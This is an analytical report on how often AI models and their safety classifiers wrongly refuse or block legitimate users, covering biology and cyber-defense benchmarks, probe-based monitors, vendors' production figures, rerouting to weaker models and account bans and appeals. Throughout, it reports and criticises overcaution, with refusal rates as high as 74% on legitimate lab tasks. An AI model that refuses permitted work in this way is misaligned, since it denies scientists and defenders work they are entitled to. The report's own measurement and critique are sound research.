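The team tested ten models: Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Grok 4.20 and 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Claude and GPT models each ran in two harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools), which made 16 configurations. Each configuration attempted every task three times.

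Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks, and the Opus models had the highest rates on both. Nearly every configuration refused the legitimate Routine tasks more often than the Red-Team tasks, which concealed hazards. Most refusals came from the companies' filters. For GPT-5.5, a filter blocked 40% of Routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%. The true refusal rates may be slightly higher, because about 10% of runs produced no usable result and the team counted them as not blocked.

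Configurations that refused more Routine tasks also refused more Red-Team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters mostly react to the wording of a request. This is plausible, but the benchmark's design makes the filters look worse than ordinary misuse might. The Routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen," while the experts who wrote the Red-Team tasks avoided such words and hid the danger so that a filter reading only the prompt could not detect it. XSTest, by contrast, keeps the wording of each pair nearly the same. The result shows that these filters could block biologists who use alarming vocabulary and still let a careful misuser through. It doesn't show how the filters would do against a careless misuser, and eight of the models in RefusalBench refused at least 96% of openly harmful requests.

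Wintermute and colleagues also asked the agents to judge whether each task should go ahead, hoping that reasoning about the biology would help. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly rejected 14.5–19.6% of Red-Team tasks, up from 13% when they were told only to do the work. But GPT-5.5's own rejections of legitimate Routine tasks also rose, to 20%. The team calls the benefit of reasoning preliminary because the filters blocked so many runs that few were left to examine.

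The paper declines to name a correct refusal rate. It says that even the Routine tasks are not "perfectly safe," and that a consumer chatbot should follow a different standard from a platform for verified scientists. It provides the labels so that developers can choose which kinds of task to allow. This is sensible, but it means that the 74% is not a pure error rate, because a developer who deliberately blocks all toxin work on a public service would count some of those refusals as successes.

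The authors also have an interest in the outcome. Several work for LatchBio, which sells software to biologists, or for American Wetware. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware says of using frontier AI for bioengineering, "my daily experience is one of frustration." For security reasons, only two of the 107 tasks are public, so most outsiders cannot check the labels. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* acknowledges that the benchmark could not separate the classifiers' performance from that of the rest of each system.

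Such results also go out of date quickly. LatchBio later reported that the current version of Grok 4.6 had the best score of any model it had tested, and was much better than earlier versions. The score is a weighted sum of Red-Team refusals and completed Routine tasks, so the ranking partly reflects how much LatchBio values refusing a hazardous task compared with completing a routine one.

### Refusals to cyber defenders

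Computer security has a similar vocabulary problem, because defenders have to discuss attacks. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 real single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request therefore came from someone with a legitimate reason to ask, and nobody selected the requests for being difficult.

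The models refused 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. It also varied greatly by task:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

These figures include vague answers as well as outright refusals, and pattern-matching software sorted the replies, so some of those counted may only be unhelpful. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

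Campbell and colleagues emphasise that requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. But the overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of requests contained such words, and that nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests without them. Their own analysis supports this. A program given only whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authorisation could barely predict refusals, while one given a numerical representation of the request's meaning predicted them well. Stopping the filter from reacting to a list of words would therefore fix little.

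Students who said they were authorised, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8% against 11.6%). These students may have been asking for riskier things. To test this, the researchers removed the claims from refused prompts, and the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of the fall may be chance, since a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it the next time. The refusal rate was 50% for requests with both attack words and a claim of authorisation, but that figure seems to rest on only about ten requests.

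Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorisation into account. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Irregular, propose in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that models instead judge a request by its technical content and ignore its stated purpose. They would weigh how much the answer helps an attacker against how much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users need it. Their approach is better for a chatbot with anonymous users, because anyone can claim to be a defender. A model has good reason to ignore that claim, but it shouldn't treat an honest defender worse for making it.

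### When a low rate does not carry over

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, found an even larger gap between a probe's false-positive rates on easy and hard prompts than the study of stacked safeguards had. Schwarz built probes for five open models, and each probe turns the model's internal activity into a score:

score = *v* · *z*

Here *z* is a list of numbers that summarises the model's activity as it reads a request. The direction *v* points from the average activity on 100 ordinary harmless instructions to the average on 100 harmful ones. The probe blocks a request if its score exceeds a threshold, which Schwarz set so that the probe would block about 95% of another 100 harmful requests.

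The probes blocked between zero and three of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. Schwarz then applied the same thresholds to 70 pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, such as spreading a malicious program and analysing it after an attack. The probes blocked 94–100% of the harmful requests, but also 69–99% of the legitimate ones. They had probably learned to recognise dangerous topics, because the harmless examples in their training data were everyday instructions that rarely touched on them.

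Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem. Even when Schwarz chose the threshold using other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and legitimate ones blocked) was 23–33%. Three more flexible kinds of probe, trained on the same broad data, blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

Training on matched pairs worked much better, reducing the average error to 4–11% for the three models on which Schwarz tried it. The information needed to separate the requests was therefore available, but the original training had failed to use it. The study's main weakness is that language models wrote the pairs and Schwarz alone decided which requests were harmful, though an automated check matched 94% of the labels.

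Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin report a similar problem with a finished product. Their *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small safety classifier for Russian and English that screens users' requests and models' replies. They also ran 34 other classifiers on many of the same benchmarks.

| Classifier | Harmless test cases | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | Plain Russian requests | 1.6% |
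| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | Russian requests with disguised spelling | 13.9% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | XSTest | 35.6% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | Hard subset of OR-Bench | 60.7% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | Russian model replies, used in development | 4.3% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | Russian model replies, held back until the end | 56.3% |
| Median of all 35 classifiers | XSTest | 10.0% |
| Median of all 35 classifiers | Hard subset of OR-Bench | 58.3% |

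A buyer who saw only the first row would expect about one false alarm in 60 harmless requests. The fairest comparison is between the two sets of model replies, where the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 56.3%. Oblakov and colleagues had used the first set to make decisions during development, and they ran the second only once, after the classifier was final. The second set has only 71 harmless replies, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 67%. All 71 respond to attempts to trick a model. More than half of the model's safe refusals in that set triggered the classifier. An ordinary customer-service bot would rarely produce such replies, but a service under frequent attack would produce many.

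These classifiers also do much worse on XSTest than current chat models. The median classifier flagged 10% of the test's harmless prompts, while none of Jordan's six models refused more than 2.8%. If a company adds an outside classifier to a model with an excellent XSTest score, the combined system may block far more harmless prompts than that score suggests.

### From hard prompts to ordinary use

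These failure rates are high partly because benchmark designers choose hard cases to expose errors and don't try to estimate how common those errors are. Deniz and colleagues do this explicitly, with a selection formula that gives the most weight to prompts that split the models evenly, because a prompt that every model answers doesn't help rank them.

Estimating how often a system blocks its users takes another number. Write *w* for the share of legitimate requests that resemble the hard prompts, *h* for the false-positive rate on those requests, and *e* for the rate on all the others:

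overall false-positive rate = *wh* + (1 − *w*)*e*

Claude Opus 5's combined rate on the hard subset of OR-Bench is 23.6%. If that is *h* and the model never refuses anything else, its overall rate is about 0.02% when one legitimate request in 1,000 resembles those prompts, and 11.8% for a user whose requests resemble them half the time. A benchmark can at best estimate *h*. Estimating *w*, the share of legitimate requests that resemble the benchmark's prompts, requires data on real use, which the next section covers.

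Tests with more ordinary work can give very different results. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark about laboratory procedures, Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models each refused none of their 1,490 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a true refusal rate above about 0.2% would be unlikely. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1% of the same tasks, so refusal rates for ordinary biology work still vary by model.

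A company that dismisses a 74% refusal rate as unrepresentative because the test uses hard cases cannot then cite a 1% rate on XSTest as proof that it rarely blocks legitimate users. Hard cases are also a normal part of the job in some professions. The Routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal came from published research, although nobody has measured what share of biologists' work resembles them.

Benchmarks are most reliable when they compare systems. Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of a set of requests about human proteins, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the same requests. The difference cannot come from one company having more suspicious customers. Paired tests also measure the other kind of error, answering requests that should be refused. *BioTIER* (2026), another biology benchmark, argues for measuring both errors together.

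Even these comparisons hold only under the test's conditions. Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on five models. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. The providers' ranking stayed the same, but a laboratory that writes its own system prompt could see a refusal rate far from the published one.

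Benchmarks also give every refusal the same weight. A refusal to invent James Bond's social security number does the user no harm, but Weidener and colleagues note that a refusal in the middle of an automated protein-design pipeline can stop the whole job. A person might get an answer by rewording the question. To measure the harm a refusal does, researchers would need to follow users afterwards and see whether they rephrased, switched to another model or gave up.

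## False positives measured on live model traffic

A company that runs an AI service can count how many real requests its safeguards stop, but it still has to work out which of those were harmless. It can do this in several ways, each of which misses certain errors.

### Measuring errors in service

The least demanding way to measure false positives on live traffic is shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real requests and logs what it would have blocked, while users get their answers as usual. This needs only access to the traffic and some computing power, so it can cover millions of requests. The resulting flag rate includes both false positives and real misuse, so in practice it is a ceiling on the false-positive rate. Shadow deployment also can't show how people react to a block. A user who would have given up after one refusal carries on, and may set off the classifier several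 more times.

To separate false positives from misuse, staff can read a random sample of the flagged requests. Suppose a classifier flags 500 of 1 million requests, and reviewers judge 180 out of a sample of 200 to be harmless. Precision is then about 10%. When misuse is rare:

false-positive rate ≈ flag rate × (1 − precision)

Here that gives 0.045%. Reviewing only flagged requests saves a lot of labour, because a sample of 200 requests from all traffic would probably include no flagged ones. But the company needs permission to read users' conversations, and it needs reviewers who know the subject. Even experts who share a set of definitions may disagree about borderline cases, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on one of its coding models. Reviewers also never see harmless requests that the model declined by itself.

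A third option is to compare users who have the safeguard with users who don't. If the company assigns them at random, it can measure changes in refusals, rephrased questions and cancelled subscriptions. Detecting small effects requires many users, and people in the group without the safeguard can misuse the model, a risk the company may not accept for biological weapons. The company can instead replay stored conversations with and without the safeguard. This shows which refusals the safeguard adds, but not how users would have responded to them. Neither method shows which added refusals were mistakes.

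### Anthropic's production figures

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for safety classifiers at Anthropic. A language model wrote the training examples, following a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content. On 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai, the company's chat service, classifiers aimed at chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, so a rate of 1% would become 1.38%. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

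The increase amounts to about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the research, reports that it was not statistically significant, but the classifiers may still have had an effect. The error bars treat the two refusal rates as if they came from separate samples. If both systems handled the same conversations and the classifiers only added blocks, chance is a poor explanation for 19 extra refusals, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase would be roughly 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points.

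The figure was also low partly because Sharma and colleagues picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives on public test data under fixed limits. An earlier prototype, which put protection first, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. When the team applied its improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

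*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the next version, which scored traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without blocking it. A low-compute probe of the model's internal activity passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% of queries. Blocking everything the probe passed on would have stopped about 110 times as many queries.

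Anthropic's own summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, overstates this result. It reports a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries", but the 0.05% is a share of all queries, including harmful ones. It also reports an 87% drop from the original system, but this compares the 0.05% with an earlier 0.38% that was a share of conversations. If conversations average five queries and each flagged conversation contains one flagged query, 0.38% of conversations is only about 0.08% of queries.

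A comparison in the paper itself uses one unit throughout:

| System | Production queries refused | Added computing cost (last generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Last-generation classifiers | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier (final design) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

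By this measure, the final design refused about 32% fewer queries than the previous generation, but more than either intermediate design. Its clearest advantage for ordinary users is its low computing overhead, which Anthropic estimates would be roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.

### Error figures in system cards

OpenAI publishes a different kind of number for its cybersecurity monitor. In GPT-5.3-Codex, a fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then decides whether it is harmful or "high-risk dual use," such as complex techniques for exploiting software flaws. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult cases that security experts had labelled:

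| | Share of dangerous cases caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About 63% of the flagged prompts and 76% of the flagged responses were therefore false alarms. OpenAI says that it accepted low precision to catch more dangerous activity and that the safeguards will sometimes block low-risk use.

Converting these figures into a false-positive rate requires knowing what share of the test prompts was dangerous. The monitor wrongly flagged about 33% of the harmless ones if that share was 20%, and about 7% if it was 5%. Precision could be lower on live traffic, because dangerous requests are rarer there, or higher, because most harmless requests are easier to recognise than the ones in the test.

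The labels are also based on OpenAI's rule, regardless of the user's purpose, so a flag counts as correct even when an authorised tester asks for help exploiting a flaw in a client's network. OpenAI expects the monitor to flag some important and valuable work of this kind, so the share of flags that affect well-meaning users is probably higher than the table implies. OpenAI notes that false alarms also add to the number of cases to review and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

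Other recent figures are relative. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the model's cyber safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. On the blog of the software vendor Waxell, Kelly quotes Anthropic as promising users of its programming tool Claude Code "around 60% fewer interventions per session" from these safeguards. Kelly calls this 60% fewer false positives, but interventions also include correct blocks, whose share of the total may have changed.

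A percentage reduction also means little without a starting point, and Anthropic's earlier figure of under 5% of Fable 5 sessions can't serve as one because it covers safeguards in every subject. Similarly, OpenAI claims in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals. Neither claim helps someone choose between the two companies' models, because each company compares its new model only with its own earlier ones.

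### Public chat logs as a substitute for live traffic

Researchers without access to a company's traffic often use public collections of prompts. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier, developed at Alibaba and two Chinese universities, that reads the internal activity of the model it protects. The paper reports how often the classifier intercepts "real-world" benign traffic, but the text traffic comes from Alpaca, a public set of instructions generated by an OpenAI model, and WildChat, a public collection of logged ChatGPT conversations.

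Six versions of PGuard intercepted 0.24–0.56% of the Alpaca queries and 7.04–9.55% of the WildChat queries. Lin and colleagues average the two datasets, which gives 3.69–5.05%, compared with 6.12–16.09% for two over-refusal benchmarks. The average describes no actual service, since it would apply only to one whose traffic was half Alpaca and half WildChat. The separate results are more informative. They are shown here for two versions of PGuard and three other classifiers:

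| Classifier | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard, best version on the benchmarks | 10.06% | 2.18% | 0.24% | 7.43% |
| PGuard, worst version on the benchmarks | 14.49% | 17.69% | 0.56% | 9.55% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.65% | 0.30% | 0.24% | 10.32% |
| WildGuard | 1.07% | 8.64% | 0.62% | 5.47% |
| GradSafe | 14.89% | 5.93% | 0.14% | 1.45% |

YuFeng-XGuard intercepted 10.32% of WildChat queries but only 0.30% of OR-Bench prompts, even though OR-Bench is a benchmark of hard cases and WildChat contains everyday conversation. Some of the WildChat interceptions may be correct, since real chat logs contain some harmful requests and the team may not have removed them all. Even so, a company that relied on the OR-Bench score could badly underestimate how often the classifier would interrupt its users.

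WildChat also allows a rough comparison with Anthropic's work. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, while PGuard intercepts at least 70 times as much. Much of the gap probably comes from scope. Anthropic's classifiers detect help with weapons of mass destruction, whereas PGuard covers 29 categories of risk, including insults, pornography and unqualified medical advice. A false-positive rate for general content moderation is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a narrow misuse control, and vice versa.

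A second check also reduces PGuard's false positives. By itself, a version of PGuard flagged 0.215% of responses to Alpaca prompts in a test. When another classifier reviewed those flags, the block rate fell to 0.056%, or 16 responses. Lin and colleagues also mention that Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini escalate less than 10% of traffic. Like Anthropic's 5.5%, that is the share of traffic that gets extra checking, which users may never notice.

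### Rerouting as a partial block

When OpenAI's monitor flags a request to GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk, the system may pass it to a less capable model, much as Fable 5's safeguards passed some cybersecurity tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. This partially blocks a legitimate user, but software that counts refusals doesn't record a false positive because the user still gets an answer.

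How much the user loses depends on the task. Suppose requests for GPT-5.3-Codex are rerouted to the previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI reports that the newer model completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks and the older one 53%, so a professional tester doing similar work would lose about a third of their successes. In Irregular's tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, however, the older model did slightly better, at 75% against 72%, so rerouting would not have made the user's results worse.

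OpenAI has said it expects its cyber safeguards to affect a "very small portion" of traffic. The phrase doesn't specify whether the portion is of requests, sessions or accounts, or how much of the affected traffic is legitimate. It also doesn't show whether the affected requests are spread across many programmers or come mostly from security engineers, or how often the weaker model fails at something the stronger one could do. OpenAI could measure the loss in performance by having both models answer flagged requests that reviewers judged harmless, then comparing the results.

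### Average rates and specialist rates

A very small portion of all traffic can be a large portion of one profession's. In this hypothetical example, a service receives 1 million legitimate requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of them:

| Who sent the request | Legitimate requests | Wrongly blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists who study pathogens | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Security engineers | 2,000 | 150 | 7.5% |
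| Everyone else | 997,000 | 50 | 0.005% |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

The company could truthfully advertise that 99.95% of legitimate requests go through, while the biologists lose nearly one request in three. The overall rate does set a limit on how badly any group can fare:

group's false-positive rate ≤ overall false-positive rate / group's share of legitimate requests

Given the overall rate, the refusal rate for the biologists, who send 0.1% of requests, could be as high as 50%. For a group that sends 0.05% or less, the service could be refusing every request. A group that sends 10% of requests can't have a refusal rate above 0.5%.

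Sharma and colleagues found a gap of this kind in their own system. Of 1,000 WildChat conversations they selected about chemistry, the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase the classifiers caused on general Claude.ai traffic. On chemistry questions from two academic tests, the classifiers' false-positive rate was 1.50% for MMLU, a broad exam, and 26.05% for GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. None of these figures measures the rate for working chemists, because WildChat's questions come from the general public, some of the blocked ones may have been dangerous, and professionals rarely ask exam questions. But the results suggest that errors become more common as the chemistry becomes more advanced.

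The team attributes the GPQA result mainly to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors than smaller ones with the same resistance to attacks. Designs that use less compute may make more of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though they had set each one to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. If a company sets its thresholds using general conversation, a change of design can shift more of the errors onto scientists without changing the average rate.

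Random sampling is a poor way to detect this, because a sample of 5,000 legitimate requests from the hypothetical service would include about five from the biologists. The company would need to sample their requests separately, which is difficult because most users never state their profession. It could instead select requests by topic, as Sharma and colleagues did, though a sample of biology questions may contain far more homework than laboratory research.

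## Account bans, appeals and what they reveal about errors

A wrongful ban usually harms a legitimate user more than a wrongful refusal, because it ends all access, even for work that no classifier flagged, while a user whose request is refused can still ask the model something else. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. Those counts give a rough minimum for the number of wrongful bans, but estimating an error rate from them requires assumptions that are hard to test.

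### From a flag to a ban

Some rules in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* concern content, such as the ban on designing weapons. Others concern conduct on the platform, including automated sign-ups, reselling access and using a new account to get around a ban. When Anthropic's monitoring finds a possible violation, the company can warn the user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access.

Anthropic lowered the standard of evidence for these steps in November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new wording. The company used to act if it learned that a user had violated the policy, and now acts if it suspects that they may have. It also added warnings and limits to the list of penalties. The change will probably catch more legitimate users, though some will get a warning when they might previously have lost their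 account. Like BIS's discretion over licences, the lower standard also makes it harder to prove that a decision was wrong under the rule.

Under the new policy, a blocked answer doesn't by itself indicate a violation, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists "repeated violations" as a reason for bans. Requiring repetition protects most people but does little for specialists. Suppose a service suspends any account that collects five flags, and its classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of an ordinary user's requests. If the errors are independent, about 1 in 6,000 of these users will reach five flags within 1,000 requests. A pathogen biologist with a false-positive rate of 30%, as in the earlier hypothetical service, will reach five flags after about 17 requests.

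Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds of violating behaviour across the customer's entire account, but its help page doesn't specify whether a threshold is a number of flags or a share of traffic. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a company whose app sends a million harmless requests a month would collect 500 false flags, so a fixed number would penalise it for being large. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, which affects members whose own accounts are in good standing.

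People check at least some of the bans. According to a letter to a banned user, quoted in Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), automated systems detected many suspicious signals and staff then reviewed them "to confirm the system's findings." Reviewers given that instruction know which answer is expected. If they reviewed every ban, they must also have had little time for each. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, and reviewing each for two minutes would have required more than 350 full-time staff.

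To appeal, a user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form, which goes to Anthropic's Safeguards team. Most banned users can still export their data, though the company may restrict this depending on the violation. Anthropic warns on its help page that replies are taking longer than normal.

### Identity prompts

Anthropic began asking some Claude users to prove their identity in April 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). An outside company, Persona, checks a government-issued photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, student cards, temporary paper IDs and digital driving licences, so a person can fail the check without anyone suspecting them of anything. Users get several attempts and can then ask for help. The section on cloud providers discusses how often such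 checks reject genuine people.

In June, Anthropic spokesperson Thariq Shihipar said the prompts were for a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and who could use the check to appeal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Anthropic's help page describes a wider use, in which a prompt may also appear when someone opens certain capabilities or as part of "routine platform integrity checks." This difference matters when counting false positives, because a prompt helps a legitimate user who would otherwise have lost the account but adds a burden for one whom the company would have left alone. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the July 2026 terms on verification data to consumer accounts, although the help page now covers checks on businesses too.

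Passing the identity check doesn't guarantee access. Business Today listed use by under-18s and sign-ups from unsupported countries among Anthropic's reasons for bans, and an identity document can reveal either. Meduza collected social media posts in which some users complained that they lost their accounts right after uploading Russian passports, even though they lived in countries where Claude is available.

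OpenAI also uses Persona to verify security professionals for a programme that gives them looser safeguards. The forum post *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* quotes a rejection message saying that either the applicant's identity couldn't be verified or their account was ineligible. Counting such messages would mix failed identity checks with rejections for ineligible accounts.

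### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

The first three columns of numbers below come from the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 updates of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page of enforcement data. The percentages are calculated from those columns.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Overturned, as share of appeals | Overturned, as share of bans |
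|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

If unappealed bans were wrong as often as Anthropic overturned appealed bans, about 47,000 of the bans in the second half of 2025 and about 1.2 million in the first half of 2026 would have been wrong.

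Between those two periods, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. All appeals, successful or not, stayed at 3.5% of bans. If the extra banned accounts had all belonged to bots that never appeal, that share would have dropped to about 0.5%. So either many of the newly banned accounts had owners who wanted them back, or the people running the bots had automated their appeals as well.

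The tripling of the success rate could mean that bans became less accurate or that reviewers became more lenient. Appellants may also have had better evidence. Identity checks started during this period, and an adult whom Anthropic had mistaken for a child could prove their age with a passport, while someone accused of misusing the model has no evidence as conclusive. Anthropic doesn't break its figures down by reason, so it isn't possible to choose between these explanations. A change in what counts as a ban is a less likely explanation. The two 2025 updates mention only violations of the Usage Policy, while the 2026 updates add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. But the wider wording already applied to the figures for late 2025, before the jump.

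The percentages are also slightly rough because appeals take time. Anthropic may have decided some of the June 2026 appeals after the period ended, and some appeals concern bans from an earlier period. If 100,000 of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided, the success rate among decided appeals would be about 14%.

### Why 1.2 million is not an estimate

The calculation assumes that wrongly and rightly banned users are equally likely to appeal. Write *v* for the share of appeals that succeed and *r* for how many times likelier a wrongly banned user is to appeal than a rightly banned one. If reviewers never make mistakes, the share of all bans that are wrong is:

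wrong share = *v* / (*v* + *r*(1 − *v*))

Small changes in *r* make a large difference to the result for the first half of 2026:

| How often wrongly banned users appeal, compared with rightly banned ones | Share of bans that are wrong | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Half as often | 19% | 2.2 million |
| Equally often | 10.6% | 1.2 million |
| 10 times as often | 1.2% | 133,000 |
| 32 times as often | 0.37% | 42,000 |

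The ratio cannot go higher than in the last row, where every wrongly banned user has appealed. The data set almost no upper limit on the error rate, since 97% of the bans would be wrong if every unappealed ban was a mistake.

*r* is probably well above 1. A paying customer who has lost months of work has a strong reason to appeal, while someone running thousands of throwaway accounts can open another. But some wrongly banned people will switch to a different chatbot instead of appealing, and a reseller whose income depends on an account may appeal every time. The true number of wrongful bans is probably below 1.2 million, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

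Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only half of the wrongly banned people who appeal, then 21% of appellants were wrongly banned, twice the success rate. If they also reinstate 5% of the appellants who deserved their bans, the figure is about 12%. Mistaken reinstatements matter most when few appeals succeed. The 3.3% success rate of late 2025 would result if every ban was correct and reviewers reinstated one appellant in 30 by mistake.

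Counting accounts also complicates the estimate, because a banned account is often not a separate person. One operator may lose 10,000 accounts in an afternoon. If 10 million of the 11.4 million bans fell on automated accounts and were all correct, and the assumption of equal error rates held only for the rest, the illustrative figure would fall from 1.2 million to about 150,000. Legitimate users can also create duplicates. Someone who is wrongly banned and signs up again without appealing breaks the rule against evading bans, and may be banned again for that. A reviewer who looked only at the second ban would call it correct, and the records would show two bans and no errors.

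Some violators are paying customers rather than throwaway accounts. Customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its policies or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue, or $1.7–2.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). This figure measures suspected misuse, not error, but such revenue gives the company a financial reason to take more care over banning a large customer than a free user. The error rates for the two groups could be very different.

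Successful appeals also mostly reflect mistakes in applying the rule. A reviewer who applies the policy correctly will reject an appeal from the student who reaches an AI service from an unsupported country, however harmless the coursework. The Transparency Hub counts only bans, so its figures also leave out wrongful warnings, limits and organisation holds.

### From wrongful bans to a false-positive rate

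An exact count of wrongful bans would give the precision of Anthropic's enforcement, but not its false-positive rate per account. That rate divides wrongful bans by all legitimate accounts, a number that Anthropic doesn't publish alongside its bans. The Next Web puts Anthropic's monthly users in the tens of millions, which is too vague for a useful estimate. The rate over six months would be about 0.05% if the 42,000 overturned bans were the only wrongful ones among 80 million legitimate accounts, but 6% if there were 1.2 million wrongful bans among 20 million. Monthly users are also a poor substitute for legitimate accounts, because they include some misusers and leave out people who were banned immediately after signing up.

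A rise in bans therefore doesn't show that legitimate users became more likely to lose their accounts. If Anthropic's user base had grown eightfold in that half-year, the risk to each legitimate user could have stayed the same. If nearly all the new bans hit bots, that risk could have fallen.

### Error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, requires providers to report on their automated content moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Online platforms must also report how many decisions they reversed after complaints.

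Article 15 doesn't define the rate of error, and the reported rate can depend more on the definition chosen than on the quality of the system. The detector in the first worked example gets about 0.1% of all requests wrong, but about 99% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. A provider could call either figure its error rate.

Combining error rates from different detection tools can also hide errors. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two main kinds of detection on its chat service, Claude.ai. Classifiers built from Claude models assess whether conversations break the rules, and a matching system compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Matching known images involves much less judgement and should rarely go wrong. The matching system also produced 84% of the child-safety reports that Anthropic made worldwide in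 the first half of 2026. An error rate for all child-safety detection would therefore mostly describe that system, and would be little use for estimating how often classifiers misread text from legitimate users such as novelists or virologists.

The overview of Anthropic's EU report contains no error rate. The report's statistics are in separate European Commission templates, a format the company calls "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai. The report covers May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the Act. An error rate for that activity couldn't simply be applied to the worldwide bans in the table, which cover different months and may have had different causes, such as a stolen payment card or a sign-up from an unsupported country.

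### Auditing a random sample of bans

A company could avoid the self-selection of appeals by having people re-review a random sample of all its bans. The reviewers should not know what the company originally decided. They could guess if every file were a banned account, so the company would mix in accounts it had left alone and remove any record of the penalty.

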